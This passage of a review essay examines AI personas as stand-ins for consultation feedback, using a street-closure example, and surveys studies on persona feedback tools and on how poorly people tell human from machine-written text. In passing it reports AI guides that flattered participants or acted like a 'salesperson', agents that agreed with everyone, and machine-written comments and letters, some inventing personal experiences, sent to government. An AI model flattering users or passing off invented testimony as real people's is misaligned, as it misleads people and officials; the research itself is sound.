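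Human spokespeople misrepresent groups too. Townsend and Lupin describe consultations under REDD+, a UN programme to reduce emissions from deforestation. In Uganda, the organisations in charge divided local people into categories such as bricklayers and charcoal dealers, then invited "representatives" those people had not chosen. In Nigeria, organisers invited villagers they considered typical, which is similar to writing a persona. The people invited in both countries were real and had a stake, but they had no authority to speak for anyone else. Evidently, feedback can come from humans and still fail to represent the group.

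A person can refuse to speak for their group, whereas an AI persona answers whatever an officer asks. An Aboriginal civil servant in Australia, called Jay in the research, kept telling colleagues to ask Aboriginal people themselves. When they continued to treat his opinions as the Aboriginal view, he responded to their questions with a blank face.

Insisting that only members speak for a group also has a drawback. Alcoff (1991) asked in *The Problem of Speaking for Others* whether it is ever valid to speak for people less privileged than oneself. Salkin, whom Stanford University quotes, warns that expecting members to do all the representing burdens them and lets everyone else think they needn't speak up. Lazar and Manuali concede that politicians often represent voters poorly and that an AI proxy might follow a voter's preferences more faithfully.

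Many uses of simulation don't replace anyone. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated respondents to check whether different groups would understand a question as intended, before human participants answer it. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) applies a similar idea to practising interviews. The officer could learn that half the personas take "access" to mean wheelchair ramps and half take it to mean deliveries, then reword the question for the real traders. The traders still speak for themselves, so the objections to substitution mostly don't apply. However, one of Kapania's interviewees warned that rehearsing with a model can commit a project to directions that real people would not have suggested. A council that let personas settle the agenda would be asking the traders to comment on concerns they hadn't raised.

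Another response is to give people control over their own stand-ins. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where an AI agent interviews a user, remembers their views and joins debates on their behalf. Users can edit or withdraw anything the agent writes, and a weekly email points them to the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. This largely answers the objections about consent and portrayal. But only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. There was reason to look, because in one debate 36 of 54 opinions that agents had written unprompted began with the same phrase.

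### If the answers were perfectly accurate

If a persona's answers always matched what the person or group would have said, many of the complaints would disappear, including the stereotypes, the blended viewpoints, the dated attitudes and the readiness to accept any premise. The worry that a persona with no stake gives careless answers would also disappear, because accurate answers would reflect a real trader's fear of losing her shop. She would still have a claim to be heard because she bears the consequences. The argument from understanding would be much weaker, since the council could rely on the answers even if it didn't understand the reasons behind them.

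Even with a perfect simulation, the argument about changing one's mind would partly hold. The simulation could predict how the hardware seller would feel after an evening with the café owners who want tables on the road. But that evening would not have happened, so she and the café owners would be no closer to a compromise, and whoever lost would have less reason to accept the result.

If models were perfectly accurate, consent would matter more than it does now. A doctor who is certain that Diego would agree to an operation still has to ask him, and a perfect model of the reluctant gig worker would reveal what he had chosen to keep to himself. Accurate models can also be used to harm the people they portray. Luo and colleagues note that a government could use a simulation of immigrants to design better services for them or to find the most effective way to deport them. People would have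 fewer errors to correct in how they were portrayed, but they could still object to being simulated at all. Accountability wouldn't improve, because officials who trusted the model completely would have less reason to face the public.

Nobody could establish such accuracy without asking the group, and asking again as its views changed. The surviving arguments also matter more in some decisions than in others. Lazar and Manuali observe that equality and authorisation matter far more when a state uses its power to coerce than when people settle conversational norms for a chatbot. A shop choosing jackets has no duty to consult its customers. Where people do have a right to a say, as the traders do, the council may not count a persona's comment as theirs under these arguments, but it may still consider a sound point about deliveries that a persona raised.

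## The view that a point should be weighed whoever voices it

On a third view, simulated feedback is a source of arguments and questions, such as whether a delivery van can use the alley behind the hardware shop. Readers judge each one on its substance and don't infer how many people agree with it. Jang and colleagues, who studied simulated Korean citizens, make a similar recommendation.

US federal agencies already have to judge public comments partly by their content, whoever sent them. Anyone may submit "data, views, or arguments" on a proposed rule, and courts have held that agencies must answer the significant comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 25 million comments on its internet rules, many of them copies of templates that campaigns had circulated. A thousand copies of a template contain the same argument as one, so Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical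 comments before extracting the claims. But the copies also show that many people cared enough to send them. The law provides for views as well as arguments, and an AI persona can help only with the arguments.

### Arguments, testimony and counts

A reader can examine the reasons in an argument without knowing who offered them. The hardware seller argues, among other things, that the shop needs deliveries and that closing the street would stop them because the van can't use the alley. Whoever wrote the comment, the officer can measure the alley, look up the van's width and ask whether the council could let vans in before nine in the morning.

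Testimony does depend on the speaker. Suppose the comment also says that the shop lost a third of its customers during last year's roadworks. If a real shopkeeper says this, the officer has some reason to believe it, because the shopkeeper saw her takings fall. A persona's shop is invented, so the comment is no evidence that this happened to anyone, though some real trader may have had the same experience. The remark that half her trade is paint and cement is also testimony, and when it comes from a persona it describes a business that doesn't exist.

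A claim such as "most of us on this street are against it" is about how many people hold an opinion. Only a survey of the street can settle it, whether the claim comes from one real shopkeeper or a hundred personas.

Many comments mix argument, testimony and counts, and some arguments are hard to separate from the people making them. If nobody can check a technical premise, readers trust whoever seems to be an expert. A complaint that traders are paying for a street everyone else will enjoy makes sense whoever says it, but how much it should count depends partly on how many traders there are and what they stand to lose. The officer can at least check testimony and counts by asking real people, for example, whether they lost trade during the roadworks.

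In the US rulemaking data, models rarely argued from experience. Such arguments made up 5.8% of human claims but only 0.8% of those from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, while procedural arguments made up 15.7% of human claims and 60.3% of the model's. The lack of invented experience is useful if readers want points they can check, but an agency relying on the model would miss the evidence that only people affected by a rule can give.

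### An empty chair at a student assembly

Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried using AI personas to raise missing points at a three-day student assembly on campus sustainability. They gave this job to a model because students at an earlier assembly had struggled to play absent stakeholders convincingly. Citizens' assemblies usually draw their members by lot, but these 19 delegates had signed up themselves and already cared a good deal about the environment. No university staff took part.

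The delegates split into four groups for a one-hour session. For the first half hour, each group drafted questions for a panel of experts while the tool recorded and transcribed the conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4o then used the transcript to invent three people whom the decision might affect but whose perspective was missing. The prompt ruled out undergraduates and required at least one person with little interest in sustainability. Each persona had a name, an income, a political leaning and a life story. Many were local small-business owners or university maintenance staff.

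Delegates read the biographies aloud and chose one persona to explore. The tool then displayed a first-person response to the group's conversation, covering what the persona disagreed with and what the group had missed. The prompt included an instruction not to be overly polite. The group discussed whether to take these concerns into account, and could also have the tool write a question for the experts from the persona's point of view.

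Afterwards, delegates rated the tool 6.16 out of 7 for sparking discussion of missing perspectives and 5.61 for usefulness. They rated the generated questions lower, at 5.42, and some found them too general. This may be partly because the model was prompted to keep questions "relatively general".

The delegates did not take up most of the generated questions, but two groups recommended panel questions that clearly came from small-business personas. The tool had generated a question about how the university could support "small businesses like mine" without imposing extra costs. In its version, one group asked whether smaller institutions could afford sustainable practices, and told the experts to consider the immediate effects on small business. The group kept the concern but removed the first-person speaker, and an expert can answer the question whether or not any business owner has ever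 asked it.

The trial had no control group, and the delegates might have thought of small businesses anyway if a facilitator had asked who was missing or if they had talked for another half hour. They also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but the day's other discussions may have contributed to that. Nobody asked business owners or university staff whether they shared the personas' concerns. This matters less when a persona raises a question than when it makes a claim about what business owners want, but a panel has time for a limited number of questions, and real owners might have chosen different ones.

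Two delegates disagreed about the biographies. One said that a persona's background helped to represent "a sort of real person that has a real problem". Another feared that the tool might stifle diverse voices by "acting as a poor substitute for actually bringing" them in, and suggested that it should just "bring up missing points". The first delegate may have been right about the problem, since environmental rules can cost small firms money, but it would take an actual firm to show how much.

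### Imagined readers and viewers

People who write or make videos can often check feedback against their own work. If an AI persona says that a paragraph needs an example, the writer can reread the paragraph and decide. In *Writer-Defined AI Personas for On-Demand Feedback Generation*, Benharrak, Zindulka and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people, mostly students and researchers, to describe imaginary readers and get their comments on a draft. The readers, played by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, included a history professor, a "mean reviewer" and a "best friend". All 16 writers found the feedback helpful, and 12 changed their text because of it.

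Writers began to speak of their personas as individuals. Two said things like "Let's see what X thinks about this", using the persona's name. Another made a sad face when told that time was nearly up, because they hadn't yet talked to the "best friend" persona. But in the questionnaire, participants generally said that using the personas did not feel like interacting with real people.

The personas had different names but often gave similar advice. Across 68 comments, Benharrak and colleagues counted 63 instances of praise and 47 suggestions to add examples. The "mean reviewer" persona stayed polite and even warned that a mean attitude might make the feedback less credible.

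*Proxona* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) built personas from real comments that viewers had left on YouTube channels. A model grouped the commenters by traits such as expertise and motivation, then wrote a persona for each group. Eleven creators questioned the personas based on their own channels and used the feedback to plan a promotional video. On a seven-point scale, they rated the conversations 6.55 for consistency but only 5.27 for reliability, and the feedback 5.18 for reliability. A persona can be consistent just by sticking to its description, even if that description isn't true of anyone.

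The creators rated their finished plans 87 out of 100 for completeness, compared with 73 for plans they had made with their usual methods. But they always used their usual methods first, and they spent about twice as long on the task with the personas. The study did not ask viewers to judge the plans.

Choi and colleagues also had six other creators compare these personas with simpler ones that the model had written directly from the comments. On five of seven channels, most evaluators thought the simpler personas seemed more like real people, although the difference was not statistically significant when they rated each set separately. They did rate the simpler personas as significantly more predictable, less diverse and less surprising. The less lifelike personas may therefore have been more useful to a creator looking for new ideas, though a surprising persona can also be wrong about the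 audience.

### The weight a character adds

Judging a point on its substance means ignoring the character who makes it, and some people in these studies found that hard. One writer had created a hardware expert persona to make sure an article was accurate, and later "felt pressured to actually make the changes" because the personas were supposed to be experts, even though their expertise was only a description the writer had typed in. The design may have added to the pressure, because most comments opened by restating the persona's role. Benharrak and colleagues had arranged this so that writers could see how their descriptions shaped the advice.

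At the student assembly, a delegate responding to a persona who worked in university maintenance said that such workers know more than the president about where waste occurs. That is a good reason to talk to maintenance staff, but not to believe the persona, because nobody with that knowledge had contributed to its answer. A persona's identity can also lead people to reject a sound point. Some delegates disagreed with personas who seemed too self-interested, although a worry about costs may be justified even if the person raising it has money at stake.

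Some of the YouTube creators treated personas as a test audience, although the researchers had told them that the personas did not represent real viewers. One asked, "Will you watch my Vlog?" Another tried to win the personas over to an idea, then dropped it because they disliked it. If a persona says a technical passage is too long, the creator can reread the passage and judge. But dislike alone gives the creator no argument to check, so dropping an idea because of it means treating the persona as evidence of what viewers want.

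### Which points get heard

Readers can judge every point fairly and still get a misleading picture if the selection of points is one-sided. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) describes a system that generates stakeholders for a proposed use of AI, such as doctors and patients for a tool that decides who needs surgery, and lists the risks for each one separately. Leaving out the patients would also leave out any risks that appear only on their list.

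It can also be hard to see how personas were chosen. Choi and colleagues built theirs mainly from the 200 longest comments on each channel, so viewers who write briefly, or not at all, had little influence on them. At the assembly, the prompt limited who could be chosen, the model chose three people within those limits, and the delegates picked one.

Using more personas widens the range of points. Spangher and colleagues pooled the comments that GPT-5 wrote under seven stakeholder personas and found that they covered 60% of the claims real commenters had made, compared with 38% without personas. For most models, the gain came mainly from writing three to six times as many claims, so a council might get much of the benefit by asking for a longer list. But most of the models' claims still match nothing in the real comments, and somebody has to work out which are insights and which are mistakes.

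A longer list also doesn't show which points matter most. The models commented on 78% to 99% of a proposal's provisions, compared with 46% for people, whose comments clustered around a few. An agency can use that clustering to see which parts of a proposal worry people. The models also expressed outright opposition in only 5% of their claims, compared with 30% of human claims. The benchmark focuses on how a rule should change, which may have encouraged the models to suggest amendments. Either way, an officer who read only comments like these might adjust the street closure without seeing the case for dropping it.

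Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, objects that tools like Fulay and Roy's assume a model can reason as an absent person would. Across 1,980 runs, groups of five AI agents began with about a third of the diversity of views found in human citizens' assemblies. The objection is strongest when a persona joins a debate as a member whose judgement counts. Flechtner accepts models as tools that support human reasoning if people keep authority over the conclusions. Using a model as a source of points for people to check can meet that condition. But agents with similar views may well keep raising the same points, which would make them less useful even as tools.

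### Points without a character

The delegate who wanted the tool to "bring up missing points" had a simple way to stop a biography from adding weight to a point. The officer would read a question instead of the hardware seller's comment: "How will shops that sell heavy goods get their deliveries, and how will customers carry their purchases to the ring road?" The question includes the kind of shop, because that matters to the argument, but omits the seller's twenty years of experience.

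AI agents may not need invented life stories to make varied points. In a small pilot covering three topics, Flechtner grouped real assembly members by their survey answers and gave each agent a profile of one group's values. The agents' views went from much less diverse than people's to much more diverse, but discussion still didn't bring their views together as it does with people.

Another option is to help the people who are present raise more points themselves. In *Beyond the Townhall*, participants discussed a street redesign with two guides openly presented as AI, one for facts and one for reflection, neither of which played a stakeholder. Funding was the most common topic after general questions about the plan. The briefing had left it out because the official documents it followed did. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) reports that an AI facilitator got groups to share more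 information, and a wider range of it, without lengthening their discussions. But the group members already had that information, so such a facilitator can't supply what only absent people know.

A guide without a stakeholder identity can still influence people. Eight of the 200 participants in the street study complained, unprompted, that the guides agreed too readily or flattered them. Some participants thought the guides were biased, and one compared them to a "salesperson" for the project.

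There are also reasons to keep personas. Fulay and Roy cite an earlier study of an online discussion platform in which persona-based prompts improved deliberation more than other prompts. Delegates in their own study said biographies made abstract concerns concrete. One said that Tony, a simulated business owner, did care about climate change but couldn't afford to. Participants in *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) wanted AI discussion partners with distinct identities so they could contrast perspectives. But the agents seemed to agree with everyone, whatever their assigned outlook, and participants rated their human peers more highly.

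One of the assembly's facilitators suggested, as a compromise, presenting the tool openly as role play. People know that an actor playing a shopkeeper is not a witness, but a moving performance may still sway them. None of these studies compared readers who saw a point with a biography to readers who saw the same point without one, so they can't show how much more weight readers give a point when a character voices it. A council could test this with its own staff by asking half to rank concerns voiced by named shopkeepers and half to rank the same concerns as a plain list.

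## Whether readers can tell human feedback from machine-written feedback

Most readers in the studies so far knew that a language model had written the text, and a council officer who commissions simulated comments knows this too. But officers also receive comments through public websites and inboxes with no statement of how they were written, and have to guess from the text whether a person or a language model wrote them.

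Experiments on such guesses also matter for simulated feedback, even when readers know its origin, because perceived authenticity depends on the same kinds of signs, such as a chatty tone or a personal story. In a detection experiment, the researchers know who wrote each text, so they can check how well each sign predicts authorship. The officer usually can't check the signs against the shopkeepers' opinions in the same way.

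### Signs that readers share and get wrong

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments with 4,600 participants. Participants read self-descriptions for job, dating and holiday-rental sites, some taken from real profiles and some generated by language models that are now several generations old. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50 to 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

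Neither money nor feedback improved participants' accuracy. It was 51.6% among those who earned money for correct answers and 51.2% among those who learned after every guess whether they had been right.

Participants' guesses still matched one another slightly more often than chance would predict, so they must have been relying on some of the same signs. To find out which, the researchers measured features of the texts and fitted two statistical models, one predicting what participants guessed and the other predicting who had written the text. These models correspond to the two links in the lens model.

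| Sign in the text | What participants took it to mean | What it really indicated |
|---|---|---|
| First-person speech, family topics | Human author | Nothing either way |
| Grammatical problems | AI author | Human author |
| Long words, unusual word pairs | AI author | Human author |
| Nonsensical or repetitive passages | AI author | AI author |

Participants also associated contractions such as "I'm" with human writers, and Jakesch and colleagues count this among the flawed signs. Even when participants used a good sign, they gave it too little weight. The odds that a model had written a text were 47% higher if the text was repetitive, but the odds that participants would say so were only 8% higher.

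A separate group of 1,300 people marked whether texts were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without having to guess who wrote them. One rule attributed a text to AI if at least one in three of these people found it nonsensical or repetitive, and it was right 58.8% of the time. People could evidently see the useful signs, but when they had to judge who wrote a text, they also relied on misleading ones. Even the rule's accuracy was low, though, and later models may well repeat themselves less.

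The remaining three experiments tested whether someone could exploit these habits. The researchers trained software on the earlier guesses and used it to select AI-written profiles that people would probably take for human. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of human-written profiles. The figure reached 71% for job profiles. This did not require more intelligent AI, since mentioning one's family takes little skill. A persona prompt that asks for a warm, chatty shopkeeper with two children may have a similar effect, even if nobody intends to deceive.

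### Newer studies and better readers

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that covered text, images and voices. The studies were too different to combine into one overall figure, but Ramos calculated an average accuracy of 58%, weighted by sample size, for texts that evaluators use to judge a writer's competence, such as personal statements, essays and academic manuscripts. Restaurant reviews, which are closer to customer feedback, were harder to identify. In one of the studies, 151 consumers were right 53.2% of the time.

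In 17 of the 30 studies Ramos reviewed, the researchers were not confident that people could do better than chance. Six reported that people could, and the other seven drew no clear conclusion. Results varied widely even for similar texts. Eight spinal surgeons couldn't tell which fellowship applicants had used AI for their personal statements, but two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy course identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Ramos used the number of readers as the sample size to calculate margins of error, so a study with two readers could hardly count as beating chance, however many texts they read. The review is therefore better evidence about typical readers than about the best ones.

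Readers also seem to do better when they know they might be dealing with an AI. In a small study in the review, women chatted with a partner who might be a person or an AI. Those who knew this beforehand identified the partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't.

People can get worse at telling human from machine-written text when they read a lot of it in one sitting. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants rated human and machine-written news almost identically when asked who had written it. Their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 judgements, but after about 30 it fell and they increasingly called everything fake. An officer reading several hundred consultation responses would go well past that point.

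People who often write with AI can be far better at recognizing machine-written text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested readers on 300 non-fiction articles, half by journalists and half by OpenAI and Anthropic models working from the same headlines. In one batch, four people who rarely or never used AI for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles as machine-written, but also about 52% of the human ones, and they rated their certainty at 4 out of 5 on average. Five people who used AI for writing all the time flagged 93% of the AI articles in that batch and only about 3% of the human ones. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong once.

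These five readers had no special training, and nobody told them when they made a mistake. They looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human journalists keep writing "says", while models vary the verb. Readers without this experience mistook any fancy word or neutral tone for a sign of AI.

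When a newer model, OpenAI's o1-pro, wrote the articles, one of the five readers caught only 17% of them, and none when the model had instructions to sound human, largely because this reader took an informal tone as a sign of a human writer. The other four still did well. But the group was small, and the researchers recruited four of its members for having backgrounds similar to the first, who had stood out in a trial. The articles were also longer and more polished than most residents' comments, and models have changed considerably since. The result shows that some people could reliably detect AI text from 2024, which is better than the average figures suggest.

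Survey answers are closer to consultation responses. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid 250 people to answer questions about drones and privacy. The survey page recorded copying and pasting, a final question asked respondents whether they had used AI, and two raters judged the answers. Of the respondents the raters suspected, 80% had also copied and pasted suspiciously or admitted to using AI. The raters and the other two checks each flagged some people the other did not. Because nobody knew for certain who had used AI, the study can't show how accurate any of the methods was.

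Some signs of AI use in the survey showed up only when the researchers compared many answers. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, compared with only one of the other respondents. A single answer naming Alan Turing would look normal. Suspected AI answers about drone data also covered more themes than other people's answers, but were more similar to one another.

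### Readers who judged personas

Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025), in *The Impostor is Among Us*, tested whether people can tell human-written personas from AI-written ones. They asked ten specialists in human-computer interaction to write one persona each without AI. All ten knew what personas were, but five had never written one. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote ten more from two simple prompts, one asking for ten outlines and the other for a fuller version of each. Every persona had a name, age, occupation, skills, motivations, attitude to technology and some further details, but no photograph. The researchers corrected spelling mistakes in the human-written personas because the mistakes might have revealed that a person wrote them.

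An online panel of 54 people, who didn't have to be designers, then read all 20 personas in random order. For each persona, they rated on separate seven-point scales how far they agreed that a human had written it and that AI had written it. They also rated qualities such as believability and consistency, and explained their decisions in their own words.

The readers could tell the two sets apart to some extent. They rated human-written personas higher for human authorship and AI-written ones higher for AI authorship. The effect sizes were about 0.4, where 0.3 counts as medium and 0.5 as large. The paper gives no percentage of correct guesses, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 58% in Ramos's review. It contradicts an earlier study that found no difference, but that study had only 11 participants.

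The personas' subject matter may have helped readers tell which ones AI had written. GPT-4o's personas were all between 27 and 50 and had white-collar jobs such as software engineer, marketer or business analyst. The specialists' personas included a 10-year-old schoolboy, a firefighter, a gardener and several retired people. After reading several personas, a reader could start to guess from the occupation alone. One reader noticed the phrase "deep-seated" in several personas and correctly concluded that AI had written them. Someone who sees only one persona can't make these comparisons.

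On average, the readers found the AI personas clearer, more informative, more positive, more consistent and more stereotypical. They rated the two sets about equally for believability and likability, even though they had some idea of which personas came from AI.

Most readers who mentioned consistency in their explanations took it as a sign of a human author, although readers as a group rated the AI personas as more consistent. One reader used this reasoning to correctly identify a human-written persona, an older woman called Anne who avoids smartphones. The same reader also wrongly attributed an AI persona to a human because its features were consistent throughout.

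Stereotypes were also an unreliable cue. One reader correctly guessed that AI had written the persona of a man in his twenties who works in IT and builds PCs, because he fitted a common stereotype. The same reader correctly guessed that a human had invented the 10-year-old who loves birds, because that seemed unusual. But another reader found a human-written persona believable and still attributed it to AI because "it seems too stereotypical to be human crafted". A third correctly guessed that a human had written the stereotypical elderly gardener who feared technology, reasoning that someone might have based him on a real person. Plenty of AI personas fit a stereotype equally well, though.

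Lifelike detail wasn't a reliable clue either. GPT-4o had given a persona called Nancy Jackson a passion for travel and cultural diversity, and one reader thought a detail that individual must have come from a human. Another reader believed that AI adds unnecessary details and humans don't, which led to one correct answer and one wrong one. Some readers thought AI wouldn't make grammatical errors, while others thought a human wouldn't make so many.

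Writing style was a better guide, and readers who went by it were mostly right. They noticed words such as "honed" and "permeating", relentless praise, and work-related hobbies such as reading biographies of successful business leaders. Lazik and colleagues note that their simple prompts may have contributed to the robotic tone, and that more elaborate prompts might remove it.

The specialists also invented their personas. Neither Henriette Bauer, a human-written 72-year-old who keeps her smartphone in a drawer, nor Jane Doe, an AI-written marketer, is a real customer. A designer who correctly guessed whether a human or an AI wrote each persona would still not know whether any actual customers were like them.

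### Imitations that seemed more authentic than the originals

*LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) is the British study that 404 Media reported on. It used 520 answers that 112 panellists gave on the BBC programme *Question Time* in 2020 and 2021. Half of the speakers in the programme data were politicians, and the rest included journalists, business people and medical experts. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo answered the same questions as if it were each panellist, with only the first paragraph of their Wikipedia page as background on that person.

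In June 2024, 948 British adults rated how likely it was that the named speaker had given each answer. They didn't know that AI had written some of the answers, so the study measured perceived authenticity, not the ability to detect AI. They rated the AI imitations as more authentic than the speakers' real answers. The difference was large when people saw one answer at a time, and small when they saw both answers side by side or read the speaker's biography.

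Participants paid some attention to who was supposed to be speaking, since authenticity ratings fell when the researchers attributed a real answer to a randomly chosen panellist. But an imitation could fit the speaker's public image without matching what the speaker had said. Participants thought about half of the imitations differed in content from the original answers. The researchers examined 50 of the pairs that participants thought differed and found that the imitation took a different stance in 13, so they estimate that about 13% of all the imitations did. An answer's authenticity rating had little to do with how closely its content matched the original.

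The comparison was somewhat unfair to the panellists, who were speaking live on television, while the model produced a tidy written answer. In 14 of the 50 pairs, only the model addressed the question. Panellists also said "I think" much more often than the model did. Real people who write to a council may have the same disadvantage. A real shopkeeper who wanders off the subject without quite answering the question could easily seem less authentic than the simulated hardware seller.

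### Letters and comments sent to government

In October 2019, three years before ChatGPT, a program built by Max Weiss posted 1,001 machine-written comments to a US government website within four days. The comments were about Idaho's request for federal approval to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (Weiss, 2019) reports that the program wrote them with the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and that they made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments the site received. After submitting them, Weiss told the agency and withdrew them.

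Many of the machine-written comments were relevant, discussing how many people would lose coverage, what the change would cost and how much paperwork it would create. Some also described invented personal experiences. After 108 online workers had practised on more obvious examples, Weiss asked them to distinguish a sample of these comments from human-written ones. They were right 49.63% of the time.

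*How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* (Kreps and Kriner, 2023) describes an experiment on how state legislators respond to machine-written letters. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, policing and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3 on these letters, had it write more, and sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators. According to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*, the legislators answered 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of the machine-written ones. Reply rates were virtually the same for gun control and health, but up to four percentage points lower for machine-written letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

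The data do not fully support Gothamist's headline. An office may reply because it considered a letter worth answering or because it answers most of its mail, so a reply does not necessarily mean that anyone believed a person had written the letter. Some letters contained signs that a machine had written them. One began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father", which made at least one legislator suspicious.

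Kreps and Kriner advised legislators to look for specific references to the district, since the machine-written letters tended to be bland. This would be little help today, because anyone can put local details such as street names into a prompt. Their other advice, that legislators may have to rely more on polls and public meetings, has held up better. Letters used to be evidence that people cared about an issue because writing one took effort, and now it takes hardly any.

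### How often an accusation is right

Suppose the council receives 1,000 comments and 100 of them are machine-written. The officer's readers are right 58% of the time about both kinds, which means they flag 58% of the machine-written comments and 42% of the human ones. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 58%, which comes from Ramos's review and describes longer texts.)

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
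|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 58 | 42 | 100 |
| Human-written | 378 | 522 | 900 |
| Total | 436 | 564 | 1,000 |

The readers correctly flag 58 machine-written comments and wrongly flag 378 written by people, so about 13% of their 436 flags are right. If the officer had picked comments at random, 10% would have been machine-written, which means the readers did only about three percentage points better than chance. If the officer throws out every flagged comment, the council loses the views of 378 residents and still keeps 42 machine-written comments.

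The calculation works for any set of comments if it uses odds, meaning the number of machine-written comments divided by the number of human ones:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of machine-written comments flagged ÷ share of human comments flagged)

In the example, the odds are 100/900 × 0.58/0.42, or about 0.15, which is a probability of 13%. The second factor describes the readers, while the first depends on where the comments came from and can vary widely. Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on the recruitment site Prolific, where they suspected 8% of respondents of using AI, and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they suspected 84%. If those shares were accurate, the council's readers would be right in about 11% of their accusations on Prolific and 88% on Mechanical Turk, with the same skill at detection.

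Skilled readers do much better. If the council's readers performed as well as Russell's five frequent AI users did individually in their first test, they would catch about 93 machine-written comments and wrongly accuse about 30 residents who wrote their own. About three in four accusations would be right.

Some people are probably more likely than others to be wrongly accused of using AI. The participants in Jakesch's experiments had the same misconceptions about AI writing, so they would tend to suspect the same kinds of people, such as those who use long words or make grammatical mistakes. In a consultation, some of those would be people writing in their second language.

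Readers already allege in public reviews that AI wrote certain books. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) collected 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. A language model flagged 38 of the reviews (4.4%) for alleging that AI had written the book, although two of them made no such claim. The accusations appeared in every category but were most common for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews, or 35%), followed by gardening books (5.7%).

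At least two accusations were false, because the books were published before ChatGPT was released. One reviewer complained in 2025 that a 2019 book had "read like copied from ChatGPT", and another made a similar complaint about a 2018 book. Dibia suggests that some reviewers now use "AI-generated" to mean generic or formulaic. Reviewers also accused guides for computer security exams of being AI-generated, which are formulaic because they follow the official exam objectives. A resident who copies a campaign group's template could come under suspicion for the same reason.

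Reviewers of gardening books had better grounds, since they pointed to an author who didn't seem to exist and photographs of the wrong plants, which others can check. Seven of the 36 genuine accusations came with no evidence. Dibia didn't know who had really written most of the books, so the study can't show what share of the accusations were wrong.

### What a perfect detector would settle

Software may soon make most of these errors avoidable. A commercial detector called Pangram did about as well as the five frequent AI users in Russell's study, and according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), the most advanced language models can now identify from a single text whether its author is human or AI. But even a detector that never made a mistake would show the officer only whether a person or a machine wrote the feedback.

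Feedback that people write with AI's help, such as residents' planning objections, is not always clearly human or machine-written. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot's help, after warning some of them that a detection tool would scan the result. Most of what they submitted matched the chatbot's text almost word for word. Tabach then showed 251 judges pairs of these pieces and asked which one a human had written, without mentioning that both writers had used AI. The judges chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time, but neither choice was really correct.

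Knowing that a comment came entirely from a machine matters most when the comment is testimony, such as a shopkeeper's claim to have lost a third of her customers. Learning who wrote a comment about the width of an alley may change how readers feel about it, but doesn't affect whether it is true.

Comments written by people may not be representative. If a perfect detector had removed all 1,001 of Weiss's machine-written comments from the Idaho consultation, 809 would have remained. Even if people had written all 809, those people had chosen to comment. The agency still wouldn't have known how many of Idaho's Medicaid recipients agreed with them, or whether they were right about what the changes would cost.

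## What readers do once they are told who is speaking

Labelling each comment with its author would save the council officer from guessing who wrote it, but the officer would still have to decide what to do with the comment. Someone who learns that the hardware seller is a persona should stop believing that her shop lost a third of its customers. But it would be another mistake to stop wondering whether the van fits down the alley.

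People often think less of a text once they know that AI wrote it. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people rated identical texts far more positively when they were labelled "Human" than when they were labelled "AI". In 13 experiments by another team, people had less trust in individuals and organisations that disclosed using AI. Whether a lower rating is a mistake depends on what people were rating and what the label gave them reason to think about it.

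### The same feedback from an AI or a teaching assistant

Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, tested whether a label changes how people work as well as what they think. They recruited 148 adults online for a tutorial on making pictures with code. The tutorial had four parts, from drawing simple shapes to a small project. After each part, participants submitted their code and received one comment on its technical side and another on its design. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the comments from the same prompt, though the wording varied because each comment responded to one person's code.

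The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. The first received comments after five seconds, labelled as AI-generated, and the second received them with the same label after a minute. The third group also waited a minute, but the researchers told them, falsely, that a human teaching assistant had reviewed their code. Earlier studies had often failed to separate the effect of the author from the effect of the wait, since people usually take longer to answer than AI, which responds almost at once.

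At the end, the researchers asked participants whether they had believed the label, and then revealed the truth. Of the 50 people in the teaching assistant group, 23 had not believed it. The table compares those who believed the label and those who didn't, separately, with the people who had waited equally long for comments openly labelled as AI. The figures are effect sizes, or differences between two averages measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

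| | Time on task | Length of code | Complexity of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed in the teaching assistant, or were unsure (27 people) | +0.61 | +0.33 | +0.22 |
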